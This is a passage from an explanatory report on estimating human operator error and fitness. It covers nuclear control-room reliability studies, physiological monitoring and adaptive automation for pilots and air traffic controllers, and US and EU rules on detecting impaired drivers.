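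Analysts were also too pessimistic in some cases. Most teams assumed that a crew that had missed the first deadline for emergency cooling would be more likely to miss the next one. But all the crews that missed the first deadline started cooling in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. The methods made too little allowance for how new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover from an earlier failure.

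The study's results could not show whether the analysts' small probabilities were right. If none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anything from 0.01 to 13 percent. The evidence is much stronger where many crews failed, and the underestimates were most apparent there.

A follow-up at a US plant gave most of the methods to at least two teams each, which made it possible to separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes the study in full. Nine teams took part, and four crews supplied the simulator data (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*). For most failures, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of 10 or less. Much of the difference came from decisions that the methods left to the analysts,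 such as how to divide up a task and how to rate the conditions.

Most teams ranked the failures by difficulty roughly correctly, but many underestimated the hardest one, where all four crews failed. The teams had visited the plant and interviewed its staff, unlike the analysts in the international study. The visits may have improved their estimates overall, but Liao and colleagues think some of the underestimates came from wrong assumptions based on the interviews.

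### Estimating error while the operator works

Human reliability analysis normally takes place long before or after the event. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would estimate an operator's error probability during the work. It is designed for digital control rooms, where operators control the plant by clicking through screens.

The system starts with a neural network that reads plant data and identifies what has gone wrong. Another component maps the written procedure onto the buttons and screens that the operator must use. The system then makes two estimates of the risk of failure:

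- **Running out of time.** A simulation called ACT-R, which models perception, memory and movement, estimates how long the operator will need. The system treats this time as uncertain and gives it a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.28. If the median is 10 minutes and the operator has 15, the chance of running out of time is about 7 percent. If the operator has 20 minutes, it is about 0.7 percent.
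- **Making a mistake in thinking.** A language model rates conditions such as workload and complexity, and calculates an error probability. It uses a method from the IDHEAS family, which the NRC helped develop to reduce the kind of disagreement between analysts that the international study had found.

A Bayesian network, a way of combining uncertain evidence, merges the two estimates into one. Xiao and colleagues describe the system as working in real time, but the language model's assessment can take up to two and a half minutes. That may be fast enough for a procedure that lasts half an hour, but it is too slow to catch a single wrong click in time.

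When the estimated chance of operator error is high, the system restricts its own automatic actions rather than vetoing the operator's decisions. It can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and it cannot act without the operator's approval. This preserves human authority, but it relies on the operator's judgement when the estimated chance of error is highest.

Xiao and colleagues tried the system on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. They say they recruited three graduate students, but later refer to six participants. The participants carried out reactor shutdown procedures, and the researchers offered a reward for speed to put them under stress. Xiao and colleagues report that the simulated task times closely matched the cursor records and that the workload estimates agreed with questionnaires the participants completed afterwards.

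Xiao and colleagues did not compare the predicted error probabilities with the errors that participants made. The participants also marked each step on a card before and after doing it, which eliminated errors of omission. The trial therefore supports the estimates of time and workload, but it does not show that the system can predict mistakes. Xiao and colleagues leave it to future research to test the system with working control room crews and to add eye tracking and brain signals.

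### How far these results answer the question

Only the exam study by Zotos and colleagues gave people and machines the same prediction task. Gemini predicted better than the study's three professors when asked one way but not the other. No such comparison exists for Centaur. For control rooms, there is good evidence of how experts predict crew performance, and of how badly they can misjudge the hardest situations, but there are no machine scores to compare with theirs.

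Three additional teams used the international nuclear study's scenarios or data as input for computer simulations of operators, but the NRC did not compare the simulation results with what the crews did.

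## Sensing stress and workload in pilots and controllers

Experts estimate a reactor crew's chance of error mostly from general conditions and cannot see how a particular operator is coping at a given moment. Body sensors might show this, and researchers have tested them on pilots and air traffic controllers, whose workload can climb within minutes. The models in this section learn from data how to estimate an operator's state, but designers usually write fixed rules for how the system responds. None of these systems blocks an operator's action, and those that do respond offer help.

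### From a signal to a label

A system needs several steps to turn a raw sensor signal into a label such as "overloaded". Electrodes on the chest detect heartbeats, and others measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Eye-tracking glasses record pupil size and where the operator looks. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often treat heart and skin signals as signs of stress or high arousal, as Hamann notes in *Windows into the mind* (2026), and use EEG to study mental workload and fatigue.

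Software then removes noise, such as the voltages from blinks, which can hide the brain's own activity. Next, it cuts the recording into windows and reduces each one to a set of numbers called features. One feature is heart-rate variability, or how much the gap between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. If three successive gaps last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the changes are 50 and 60. A common measure squares the changes, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 55 milliseconds. Gaps of 800, 810 and 805 give only 8. Variability usually falls as arousal rises. EEG features include the strength of particular rhythms. As a task gets harder, theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second) tends to increase and alpha activity (8 to 12) tends to decrease.

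Finally, a model combines the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. The model learns from windows that people have already labelled, so the source of those labels determines what the score means. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) used the difficulty of the traffic as the label. Each trainee controller handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic, and these recordings calibrated the workload score. A model trained this way can recognise the effect of hard traffic on a person's brain, but it has no examples of controllers who can no longer cope, so it cannot learn to recognise them.

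Other researchers use operators' mistakes or operators' own reports of how they feel. Two systems described as measuring "stress" or "workload" may therefore have learned to recognise different things.

### Why high arousal is a poor guide to performance

An operator can perform well while highly aroused. Aricò and colleagues cite research in which performance declined when events came either too fast or too rarely, so some pressure helps. A pilot's heart should beat faster during a difficult landing. A monitor that treated a faster heartbeat as a sign of unfitness would raise most of its alarms when the pilot was making an appropriate effort.

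The same signal can also have several causes. Fear, excitement, concentration and exercise all speed up the heart. A large smartwatch study at Leiden University, *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025), shows that a measure of arousal may reveal little about whether someone feels stressed. The researchers gave students a Garmin watch for 85 days and asked them four times a day how stressed they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The watch calculated its own stress score of 0 to 100 from heart rate, heart-rate variability and activity.

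Among the 730 students with enough data, the watch's score rose by an average of only 0.49 points out of 100 for each one-point rise in reported stress, or about three points from the bottom of the reporting scale to the top. The standardised association was 0.026, where 0 means no relationship. For a substantial number of students, the watch's score tended to fall when they felt more stressed. The watch did better on sleep, with an association of 0.26 between the hours it recorded and reported sleep quality. Its "body battery" score had an association of 0.08 with tiredness, in the expected direction.

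Siepe and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result on stress. The watch can record positive excitement as stress. They also cite a vaccination study in which the watch's stress readings rose even in people who reported no side effects, so the body may be under strain without the person feeling it. Garmin keeps its formula secret, and an odd break in the scores at 25, where the "no stress" category ends, suggests that the company may have adjusted them to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. The students' answers came from only one question, and most students usually reported little stress, which left less variation for the watch's readings to match.

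*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) also finds that Garmin's score had only marginal value for predicting how stressed people felt, and that plain heart rate did better. Neither result rules out using such signals for safety, since a score that predicted mistakes would be useful even if it had nothing to do with feelings. But a designer would have to test whether the score predicts mistakes, because the watch's "stress" label doesn't show that it does.

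### Recognising an error after it happens

McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, compared pilots' body signals with their mistakes, both in a laboratory and in an aircraft flown by another pilot. Nine commercial pilots used a tablet to track convoys from radio messages, classify targets on the ground and acknowledge warnings within five seconds, and the tablet logged their errors. The flights included level flight and three-minute spirals at twice the normal force of gravity.

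The researchers trained models to detect whether a one-second window contained an error. Half of the windows did, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Signal | Laboratory | In flight | In flight, on a pilot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 89.2% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Eye tracking (four pilots) | 83.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Heart | about 52% in all conditions combined | | |

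McGuire and Moshfeghi attribute the poor result from heart data to the physical demands of flight, but these cannot fully explain it, because the figure includes data from the laboratory, where the pilots sat still. A one-second window also holds only one or two heartbeats, too few to measure variability, although windows of five to ten seconds did no better.

The last column of the table deals with a common weakness of such models. Brains and bodies differ, so a model may work only on the people who supplied its training data. The accuracy of the EEG model fell by only one percentage point when the researchers tested it on a new pilot. Brains may respond to errors in much the same way, or the model may have learned something else the pilots had in common, such as the movement of answering a question on the tablet. Separating these explanations would require comparing wrong answers only with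 right answers to the same kind of question. All nine pilots were also men recruited through one company, BAE Systems, and they all did the same tasks. When the researchers trained a separate model for each pilot, accuracy ranged from 72 to 92 percent.

These models detect errors that have already happened. The brain's response to an error typically comes within half a second, so a fast system could prompt the pilot to check an action before it had much effect. McGuire and Moshfeghi's experiment does not show that warning signs can be detected before an error. They list the lack of advance prediction among its limitations, but they also say their work shows that detecting such signs is feasible.

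Errors would also be much rarer in real flight than in the test. The reported figures for new pilots imply that the EEG model caught about 83 percent of errors and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the other windows. Suppose it checked a pilot every second for an hour and one second in 100 contained an error. It would catch 30 of the 36 errors and raise roughly 450 false alarms. Pilots would be unlikely to tolerate an alarm every eight seconds, so a usable system would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more errors.

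### Predicting what the operator has noticed

Mistakes often begin when an operator loses track of what is going on. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers usually measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking the operator questions, which is impossible in a real cockpit. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried to predict the answers from body signals.

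In one study, 31 people, only seven of whom had flown an aircraft, did a set of flight-related tasks designed by NASA. They watched gauges, answered radio calls, managed fuel tanks and took over steering when the autopilot failed. The simulation lasted 24 minutes and stopped 12 times for 18 yes-or-no questions. These tested perception, such as whether a pump was on, comprehension, such as whether a tank was filling, and prediction, such as whether the tank would breach its limit within 30 seconds. Six kinds of sensor recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeats, breathing and skin conductance.

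The researchers scored their models by Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction of new data and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. A model free to choose features from all six sensors scored 0.36 for total awareness, 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension and 0.26 for anticipation. Combining a separate prediction from each sensor raised the total awareness score to 0.41. Using only EEG and eye tracking raised it to 0.48, after the researchers dropped one participant who had no data from either sensor. At a score of 0.48, the typical error is about 28 percent smaller than when always guessing the average. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals contain real information but may not yet be useful for intervening during work.

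These modest results may still overstate how well the models would work on a new operator. Every participant appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could identify a person from their typical signals and predict their typical score. Each awareness score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so scores in the test data could be partly based on the same answers as scores in the training data. The researchers checked their method by shuffling the scores, and the models built on shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average. But shuffling also breaks the link between people and their scores, so the check cannot measure how much of the original models' success came from identifying individuals.

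Some systems calibrate for each operator, as Aricò and colleagues did with six minutes of traffic, so they don't have to rely on a model trained only on other people. This seems sensible given the Leiden results, where the relationship between the watch's readings and reported stress was positive for some students and negative for others. But calibrating adds work before a shift, and a calibration done in quiet conditions may fit poorly during a difficult shift.

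### Help that starts when workload is high

An estimate of workload is useful only if the response to it improves the work. Researchers tested this in 2007 with people controlling simulated drones. A neural network estimated workload from body signals in real time, and the system gave help when workload was high. Operators performed better with this help than with none, and better than with help at random times, which shows that the timing mattered. The benefit was larger when the researchers set the trigger for each operator than when they used a group average.

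A later drone simulation compared help triggered automatically by body signals with help that operators switched on themselves. Performance was slightly better at first when operators made the choice, but results with the automatic trigger improved over the following sessions. Another experiment, on supervising several uncrewed vehicles, triggered help when operators became too inaccurate at spotting changes on a map. This improved their accuracy and lowered their workload more than help that did not depend on performance. A performance trigger needs no electrodes, but it can act only after performance has fallen.

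Aricò and colleagues brought the idea to air traffic control. Twelve students near the end of their training at a French aviation school directed simulated traffic while wearing EEG caps. When the workload score passed a threshold, the radar display changed in four ways:

- It showed only critical alarms.
- It highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio.
- It marked possible collisions with a shrinking box, which is easier to notice than a colour that blinks.
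- It hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, the block of airspace that the controller manages.

Each student completed one 15-minute scenario with this help available and one without it. The help came on mostly during heavy traffic, and it reduced workload. The researchers wanted it to stay off in light traffic because having too little to do can also harm performance.

The experiment compared EEG-triggered help with no help, so it does not show whether EEG triggered the help at better moments than a simple count of aircraft would have, or whether some of the changes should be on all the time. A better collision alert, for instance, would presumably be useful in light traffic too. Hiding aircraft is also risky, because the controller cannot respond to an aircraft that the software has wrongly hidden.

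Too much help creates the opposite problem. When automation handles most of the tasks, the operator stops paying attention. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with automation triggered by brain signals.

### A trial with working controllers

The CODA project, funded by the EU's air traffic research programme SESAR, has built an assistant that predicts traffic, upcoming tasks and the controller's mental state, then proposes handing some of the work to an AI. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs. In light mode, it recommends taking over a routine task and waits for approval. In strong mode, it takes over the task after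 notifying the controller, who can cancel the takeover within a short time or reclaim the task later. The controller alone keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts between their paths.

Fixed rules choose the mode. The system rates traffic, tasks and mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. For each factor it calculates

*S* = *w*₁ × current rating + *w*₂ × predicted rating,

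where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5. The system takes the largest of the three scores and moves up a mode if it stays above a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving back down is lower, which stops the system from switching back and forth.

The assistant cannot enter the strong mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This is cautious, but a loose sensor could leave an overloaded controller without the strongest help. Veyrié and colleagues say that signs of strain are meant to support a move to more automation when traffic or tasks are also demanding. But the formula uses only the largest score, so a confident reading of high strain could trigger the strong mode by itself, even in light traffic.

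CODA takes on more work when the controller is struggling, whereas NuHF-Claw, the control room system in the previous section, limits its own automatic actions when the estimated chance of human error is high. CODA's approach relieves the operator sooner, and it is easier to justify because the tasks it handles are routine and the controller can take them back.

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports on a trial of CODA in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers directed realistic simulated traffic, with people playing the pilots over the radio. CODA could assign whole flights to an AI, either with the controller's approval or automatically. Stress and fatigue fell, vigilance and situation awareness improved, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, even though preventing workload peaks was one of the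 project's main aims. Bonelli attributes this to unfamiliarity with the system and the extra work of monitoring the flights the AI handled.

The trial had only four controllers, so it is weak evidence for any particular benefit, though it can show that the system runs and that controllers can work with it. According to Bonelli, EEG reliably assessed all the mental states in real time, and predictions of future workload and fatigue were reasonable, but predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little.

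### Choosing a response

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the programme, describes other options for an assistant like CODA, including requesting that the sector be split so that a second controller can take part of it. The table compares the main ways to respond to an overloaded operator.

| Response | Example | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the display | Hide irrelevant aircraft | Lower workload than with no help, in 12 trainees |
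| Take over a task | Let an AI handle routine flights | Fewer conflicts at peak traffic but no significant change in workload, in four controllers |
| Suggest a break | Ask the controller to hand over at the next quiet moment | Not tested |
| Call a colleague | Ask for the sector to be split | Part of CODA's concept, but the Madrid trial tested only the assignment of flights |
| Remove authority | Lock the controller out and give the sector to someone else | Not tested |

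Giving controllers a break or having a colleague take over has a practical advantage over new automation, since control centres already have staff who can do this. But a handover takes time because the new controller must first learn where the aircraft are and what instructions their pilots have received. An alarm at the height of a traffic peak therefore comes too late. Breaks and handovers depend on good predictions of workload over the next half hour, which traffic forecasts may supply better than sensors on the body.

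The experiments compare the same operators with and without help, so none of them supports removing an operator's authority because of measured stress or workload. To justify removal, researchers would have to show that operators the system classifies as unfit do worse than their replacements, including during the handover. A workload score learned from traffic would be especially unsuitable, because it would tend to remove controllers when the sector was busiest and hardest to hand over.

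The case is weaker still when incapacity is rare. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a controller who cannot continue, and a detector performs as well as the EEG error model did on new pilots. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct. The threshold rule would require at least one in three to be correct if removing a capable controller did half as much harm as leaving an incapable one in place. The case is stronger for an unconscious pilot, who cannot act at all and shows much clearer signs.

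### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include heartbeats and brain activity as well as faces and voices. Its preamble expresses doubts about the science behind such systems and cites their limited reliability, the difficulty of applying them to different people and situations, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

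Fatigue falls outside the ban because the preamble treats it as a physical state, like pain, rather than an emotion. The preamble gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Such systems therefore do not need the safety exception.

Stress is harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly. They define safety as protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to protect property from theft or fraud. They also rule out general monitoring of stress levels at work, and list a system for detecting burnout or depression in employees as an example that remains illegal. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final say on interpretation.

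An assistant that measured a controller's stress only to prevent collisions, and collected no more data than it needed, would have a strong claim to the exception. A system that used the same sensors to give managers a monthly chart of each controller's stress would not. Mental workload is harder to classify because it is neither an obvious emotion nor a purely physical state. Its classification may therefore depend largely on what the designer says the system infers, even though the signals for stress and workload overlap. Relabelling "stress" as "workload" should not be enough to avoid the ban if the system still responds mainly to fear or anxiety.

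### Safety benefits and workers' objections

The case for monitoring begins with human error, which McGuire and Moshfeghi say contributes to 70 to 80 percent of aircraft accidents and incidents. Sensors can record continuously without interrupting the work, and might reveal strain in an operator too busy to ask for help. Controllers could also benefit from a record showing that a sector was understaffed. These are good reasons to continue the research, though the error figure does not measure how many accidents involved strain that sensors could have detected in time.

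Workers have reason to object even if the sensors are accurate. Recordings of the heart and brain can reveal health problems unrelated to the shift, and a pilot or controller can lose a licence over a medical condition. An employer could also use stress scores to decide whom to promote or dismiss. People who feared this might avoid the sensors or try to appear calm, which would make the data less useful for safety.

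Veyrié and colleagues state that CODA's mental-state score indicates a need for support and is not a direct label of fitness for duty. However, the SESAR Joint Undertaking describes an assistant that assesses whether controllers "would be capable of handling the anticipated workload". An employer could easily read that assessment as a judgement of fitness. Deleting the data after each shift, or keeping it from managers, would give stronger protection than a promise about the score's purpose.

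The relief may also not last. The Madrid trial showed no measurable increase in the number of flights a sector could handle, but Bonelli expects that CODA will probably allow one. If managers respond to lower stress by adding traffic, controllers could be under as much pressure as before, with more aircraft to watch and an AI handling some of them.

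## Cars that judge whether the driver is fit

Drunkenness is a much stronger reason to stop a driver than measured stress is to take a controller off duty, because drunkenness raises the risk of a crash and blood alcohol has a standard measure and a legal limit. In 2021 the US Congress ordered regulators to require new cars to detect drunk or otherwise impaired drivers and restrict their driving. Regulators have not yet issued the rule, partly because so few trips involve drunk drivers that even a very accurate detector would stop many sober people.

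### What Congress ordered

The order is Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The section is also known as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, and its full name honours the Abbas family. AM 590 The Answer's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* reports that a driver with almost four times the legal alcohol limit killed five of them in January 2019 as they drove home to Michigan.

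The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for US cars, may require either of two kinds of system, or a combination. One monitors how a person drives and identifies whether the driver "may be impaired". The other detects whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05. If either system detects a problem, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Congress's definition thus allows a system to block driving entirely or only restrict it, for example with a low top speed, and does not mention an override.

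Detection must also be passive. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking for public comments, takes this to mean that the system works without any direct action by the people in the car, so a sensor that drivers have to breathe towards does not qualify.

NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three years, until 15 November 2027, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. In its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, the agency gave no date for a rule and said it still had to resolve questions about the technology's readiness, test procedures, consumer acceptance, cybersecurity and privacy.

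Some members of Congress want to drop the requirement. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule (Hoodline, *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy proposed an amendment to repeal the requirement in April (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026), and Representative Eric Burlison offered another in May. In *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column from late October, Fix notes that NHTSA had not yet formally proposed a rule.

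### Measuring alcohol or inferring impairment

A car can measure a driver's alcohol level through breath or touch. Touch sensors use tissue spectroscopy, which estimates the alcohol under the skin from how the tissue absorbs light. The car then applies a fixed rule, comparing the reading with the limit. NHTSA and an industry group have worked on both sensors since 2008. In a December 2024 report to Congress, also titled *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA said the project expected carmakers to be able to license a breath sensor by the end of 2025 and then to need another 18 to 24 months to build it into vehicles. By February 2026 several states were testing a version in their own vehicles, but drivers had to blow toward the sensor, and NHTSA said the sensors were not ready for cars on general sale.

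Testing a driver with a passive breath sensor is harder than with a breathalyser, because the sensor has to distinguish the driver's breath from that of passengers who may be drunk. If it fails, the car could wrongly stop a sober person from driving drunk friends home.

The alternative is to infer impairment from the driver's eyes and steering. Cameras can track gaze and head position and record how much of the time the eyes are closed, while other sensors detect weaving within the lane. The software that interprets camera images usually learns from data. Carmakers already use such systems to detect drowsiness and inattention, but NHTSA points out that engineers have no agreed definition of impairment and that a system may struggle to tell one kind from another. Confusing them matters because an alert might restore a drowsy driver's attention but cannot make a drunk driver sober. A system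 that relies on steering also can't stop an impaired driver from setting off, because it has no evidence until the car is moving.

NHTSA reported in 2024 that its researchers had reviewed 331 technologies and found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment during driving. According to Consumer Reports, a few suppliers say that their existing camera systems can detect intoxication and that several models from Japanese manufacturers will include the feature. However, NHTSA knew of no independent test showing the accuracy it wants.

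### What 99.9 percent accuracy would mean

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has a drunk driver. Suppose every car checks its driver once per trip, and the check correctly classifies 99.9 percent of sober drivers and 99.9 percent of drunk ones.

| | Trips per year | Blocked | Allowed |
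|---|---|---|---|
| Sober driver | 226.9 billion | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Drunk driver | 127 million | 126.9 million | 127,000 |

About 64 percent of the blocks would be wrong. A sober person who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect one wrongful block a year.

NHTSA's own estimate is lower. It told Congress that 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrongful restrictions and missed drunk drivers, but it did not show a calculation. The estimate may be lower because a sensor's errors are not spread evenly. Someone who has drunk nothing is far below the limit, so a device that measures alcohol should make most of its mistakes with people who have had a few drinks. If the 0.1 percent error rate applied only to 10 billion trips after some drinking, for example, there would be about 10 million wrongful blocks. This reasoning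 is less reassuring for cameras, since a tired driver who has drunk nothing may still look drunk.

The inputs are also rough. The trip figure is from 2022, while the figure for drunk-driving episodes is from 2020 and relies on drivers' own reports in a survey. If there were twice as many drunk trips as estimated, slightly under half of the blocks would be wrong. On the original figures, the car could wrongly stop only about one sober trip in 16,000 for nine in ten blocks to be correct.

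By the threshold rule, blocking would still be worthwhile if letting a drunk trip go ahead did at least 1.8 times as much harm as stopping a sober one. NHTSA's figures give a crude estimate of the harm from a drunk trip. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher. The agency estimates that alcohol is a cause of 94 percent of such crashes and that the resulting deaths cost society $165 billion, which is about $1,300 per trip when spread over 127 million drunk-driving episodes.

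The system would then do more good than harm if the average wrongful block cost less than about $730. A five-minute delay costs far less than that, but a missed flight or a lost job may cost more. The estimate leaves out the price of the equipment and injuries, the latter of which would strengthen the case for blocking. It also assumes that no blocked driver finds another car. Still, it suggests that the number of mistakes matters less than how quickly a sober driver can recover from one.

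Drivers also have to tolerate the system. US safety standards must be "practicable", and NHTSA quotes a court ruling that a device would hardly be practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but it does not forbid owners from doing so. In the early 1970s, for example, regulators accepted interlocks that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated them, many disconnected them, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. Drivers wrongly judged to be drunk would have more reason to be annoyed than those who had forgotten to buckle up.

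### Breath tests for convicted drivers

Ignition interlocks for alcohol avoid several of these problems. A court or licensing authority can order a person arrested for or convicted of drunk driving to install one. The driver blows into the device, and the car will not start if the breath contains more alcohol than a preset level. This is a hard veto based on a fixed rule. Because a sober friend could supply the first breath, the device also requires new samples at random times during the trip (Walford, 2026, *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*).

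An interlock measures alcohol directly, from a breath the driver deliberately gives, and it tests people who are much more likely than average to drive drunk. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the driver is drunk in 1 of every 100 attempts to start the car. With the same 99.9 percent accuracy, a device that checked 100,000 attempts would correctly block 999 and wrongly block 99, so 91 percent of its blocks would be right.

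Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigns for interlock laws, collected figures from the main suppliers. Its *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) counts just under 5.7 million blocked starts at 0.08 or above between December 2006 and the end of 2025. Most states set the devices at 0.02, and at that level the total is 44.2 million. In 2025, 13 percent of blocked starts were at 0.08 or above. The devices are supposed to stop drivers who have drunk even a small amount of alcohol, so the rest were not false alarms.

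Not every blocked start prevents a crash. The same person may try several times in one night, and most drunk trips end without a death. NHTSA's figures imply about one alcohol-caused death per 11,000 drunk trips, so 5.7 million prevented trips would correspond to roughly 520 lives saved over 19 years. The number would be higher if convicted drivers are more dangerous than the average drunk driver, and lower if the 5.7 million includes repeated attempts.

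Better evidence comes from comparing outcomes with and without interlocks. MADD cites a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention finding that interlocks reduce repeat offences by 67 percent compared with licence suspension alone. It also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers cuts drunk-driving deaths by 26 percent. MADD acknowledges that people can relapse once the device is removed. Many offenders never have one fitted, because 37 states do not require every offender to use an interlock before getting a licence back.

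### Once the car is moving

Refusing to leave a parking space is usually safe, but stopping on a road may not be. NHTSA warns that another vehicle could hit a car that stops in its lane, and that a drunk driver could end up stranded in an unfamiliar area.

These dangers exist even when the machine has judged the driver correctly, so the threshold rule needs another term. Let *S* be the harm that stopping at that place risks whoever is driving. With *p*, *L* and *C* as before, stopping is better when

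*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *S*.

If the car is certain that the driver is drunk, *p* is 1 and the condition becomes *L* > *S*. A drunk driver two minutes from home on an empty street may do less expected harm by finishing the trip than by stopping in a fast lane. *L* shrinks as the trip goes on because there is less driving left to prevent. With an unconscious driver, *L* is close to the harm of a certain crash, so even stopping in the lane may be the best choice.

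When a driver fails an interlock test during a trip, the device records the failure and may set off the lights or horn, but it does not shut down the engine. A car that detected drunkenness on the road would likewise need a response between doing nothing and stopping abruptly. It could stay farther behind the car ahead, brake earlier in an emergency, cap its speed where traffic is slow, or direct the driver to a safe place to park and then refuse to restart. NHTSA says it is still studying such measures, and one of its projects is developing a dashboard warning for alcohol impairment.

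Detecting drunkenness before departure therefore has a large advantage, which favours alcohol sensors over steering data. But a check before departure can miss drivers who drink on the road or who set off while the alcohol from their last drink is still entering the blood.

### Warnings and emergency stops in Europe

European law has concentrated on problems that a warning might fix. Consumer Reports notes that driver monitoring is now mandatory in new cars there but not in the United States. Since July 2024, the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required all new cars to have a drowsiness warning system, which estimates the driver's alertness from data such as steering. Since July 2026, all new cars must also have a distraction warning, which alerts a driver who has looked away from the road for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or about six seconds at lower speeds. Neither system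 has to slow the car. New cars must also be easy to fit with an alcohol interlock, but the regulation does not require the interlock itself.

At 100 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. NHTSA is concerned that drivers may learn from time limits like this that looking away is fine as long as no alarm sounds.

The potential benefit is large. NHTSA estimates that distraction caused about 12,400 US deaths in 2021, almost as many as alcohol. It also cites studies in which sounds, visual alerts and a vibrating seat belt improved sleepy people's driving, and evidence that warnings in several stages may work better than a single one. Much of this research took place in simulators, and a warning that briefly wakes a driver does not replace sleep.

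Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes further than the law. Its 2026 criteria reward cars that continuously track the driver's eyes and head, recognise impairment from causes such as alcohol or drugs, and come to a controlled stop if the driver stops responding. Manufacturers may ignore these criteria, but they lose points if they do. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety similarly plans to add features against impaired driving to the requirements for its top award by 2030.

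United Nations Regulation No. 79, which covers steering systems, permits a car to take over from an unresponsive driver and steer itself to an emergency stop. The car first warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on the hazard lights and slows down, and some systems can also move towards the side of the road. A driver who was only daydreaming can take back control.

Such a system treats a lack of response as evidence that the driver is unfit, without determining whether the driver has fainted, fallen asleep or had a stroke. This solves much of the problem of rare events, because a false alarm ends as soon as the driver reacts and delays an alert driver by a few seconds instead of preventing the trip. The system does little about drunk driving, since most drunk drivers can still respond to a warning and would be allowed to continue.

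### Privacy and the "kill switch"

Opponents of Section 24220 often call the technology a kill switch and warn that the government could use it to disable cars remotely. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* opposes the mandate but rejects this claim because none of the passive systems in development works that way. Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide If You’re Too Impaired* notes that the law does not require a remote switch and would apply only to newly built cars.

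Concerns about data have a firmer basis. Consumer Reports reports that carmakers collected and sold driving data without customers' knowledge, and that some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result. A record of suspected drunkenness would be far more damaging than a record of hard braking, especially if many entries were wrong. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, argues that the sensors should collect only the data they need and keep it inside the car. The EU already requires this of drowsiness and distraction warning systems, which must keep their data within the system and delete it immediately after processing. A US rule could copy that requirement without making detection less accurate.

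### What an emergency override would need

The hardest cases are emergencies. A car might wrongly refuse to move when a sober parent needs to take an injured child to hospital. A driver who really is drunk might need to escape a wildfire or a violent partner but, unlike the parent, couldn't show that the car had misjudged their sobriety.

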